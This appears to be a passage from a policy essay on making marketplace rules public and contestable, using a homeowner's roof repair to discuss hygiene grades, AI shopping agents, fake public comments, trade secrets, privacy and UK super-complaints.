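Short ratings shown where people make their choice may work better, though the evidence is mixed. Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in their windows in 1998. Jin and Leslie found that inspection scores rose and that hospital admissions for food poisoning fell by about 20%. In 2019 Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader re-examined the data and attributed the fall in admissions to the end of a regional salmonella outbreak. Lenient grading by inspectors may also explain part of the rise in scores.

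Low readership matters less than it seems for a register of rules. Few small investors read exchange filings, and the system relies on brokers, rivals and lawyers to read them. Saving $30 on a roof repair isn't worth spending an evening reading the terms, but an extra $30 on each of 1,000 repairs adds up to $30,000, enough to pay a consumer group to read them once. This works only if somebody can act on what the readers find. Bakos and colleagues tested the theory that a few careful shoppers keep sellers honest for everyone, and concluded that too few shoppers read the terms.

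Agents could change those numbers by reading every marketplace's rules before choosing one for a homeowner. An agent could report that one marketplace splits the difference and another asks roofers for sealed quotes. A homeowner who had set a high limit would then know to prefer the second. If many agents did this, a marketplace with unpopular rules would lose customers without anyone filing a complaint.

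This check would miss some rules. An agent can't be relied on to criticise a bargaining habit that comes from its own training, and the company behind it may earn commission from one of the marketplaces. Platforms can also keep agents out. In August 2026 a US appeals court lifted an injunction that Amazon had won against Perplexity's shopping agent, holding on the record before it that the user who directs the agent is the one accessing Amazon's systems. The ruling helps agents under one American computer-crime law, but William Fry finds nothing in the Digital Fairness Act that would require merchants to admit them.

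Agents could write objections as well as read rules, which could ruin public comment. When the US Federal Communications Commission consulted on internet rules in 2017, it received more than 22 million comments, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A regulator can respond by weighing the arguments and ignoring the number of comments, as the SEC is supposed to do. Signed mandates could also show that a real person backed each objection, though this would somewhat disadvantage people who prefer to complain anonymously.

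### Gaming, secrecy, privacy and cost

Companies often object, with some reason, that people will exploit a published rule. A roofer who knows about the equal split, for example, gains by overstating their minimum. The Platform-to-Business Regulation allows for this by not requiring platforms to reveal their algorithms or anything that would help sellers deceive consumers by manipulating the rankings. But a roofer with 200 jobs a year can work out the formula from experience, so secrecy mostly keeps it from homeowners.

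Stock exchanges publish their rules for matching orders but let traders hide the orders themselves. Traders still exploit the rules. Most exchanges fill the earliest order first when prices are equal, so traders have spent heavily on faster connections. Because this rule was public, a rival called IEX could argue openly for delaying orders by 350 microseconds, and the SEC approved it as an exchange in 2016.

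Trade secrets are a weaker objection to publishing a rule than to publishing code. A mobile-phone company refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. If a company claims a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the customer's interest in an explanation. The ruling covers automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, so an extra $200 on a roof may not qualify. Lewis Silkin reports that EU governments also want lighter information duties for low-risk data processing.

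Privacy is mainly an issue when auditors see data, because a register contains rules and no customer details. The governments' text would add an article on when data without names still counts as personal. The article follows a court ruling that the same data can be personal for one party and not for another. The data could be personal for the marketplace, which knows whose roof it was, but not for an auditor with no reasonable means of finding out.

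Small businesses worry most about cost. SMEunited, which represents them in Brussels, objects that the Digital Fairness Act imposes overlapping requirements on small firms and creates legal uncertainty, according to EUbusiness' *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). Most of the proposals here would apply to marketplaces and developers, not roofers, though a marketplace could pass the cost on in its fees. A regulator could require full filings only for rules that move more than a set sum each year. Other rules could go through the exchanges' fee procedure, under which they would take effect immediately but could be suspended later. The threshold would have to count a rule's total effect, or a marketplace could raise the seller's share a little every month and never make a full filing.

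### Complaining together

British law has a procedure well suited to the homeowner's complaint. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, approved consumer groups can send regulators a "super-complaint" about any feature of a market that seems to be significantly harming consumers. The groups don't need to show that a contract was broken or identify a particular victim, and the regulator must publish a reasoned response within 90 days.

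In 2018 the charity Citizens Advice filed a formal complaint with the UK competition authority about the "loyalty penalty", the higher prices that companies charge customers who don't switch. It estimated the cost at £4.1 billion a year across five markets. The problem didn't show up in any single renewal letter. The authority recommended action that December. Since January 2022, more than three years after the complaint, the financial regulator has barred home and motor insurers from charging renewing customers more than equivalent new ones. The complaint was not the only cause of this change, because the regulator had already begun its own study of insurance pricing.

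EU countries allow something similar in court. Since 2023, approved consumer organisations have been able to sue on behalf of groups of people for compensation or an order to stop a practice. They have to show that the trader broke a law, and an equal split may not break any.

A consumer group that took up the homeowner's case would first have to find out what the arbiter does, and a register would save it months. It would then have to decide what to ask for. It could ask for an arbiter that ignored urgency, but that arbiter would need to know more about each repair. It could also ask for buyers to get a larger share of the gap, which would lower every price a little, but desperate people would still pay more.

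The roofer who can't post the bond has a harder time objecting, because super-complaints are for consumers. A trade body could raise the matter, but its members have already paid their bonds and may not want the competition. A consumer group could argue that the bond leaves homeowners with fewer roofers and higher prices, and ask the marketplace to accept an insurance policy instead. Some of its members would disagree, because they were glad to get the $1,000 when their roofer didn't turn up.
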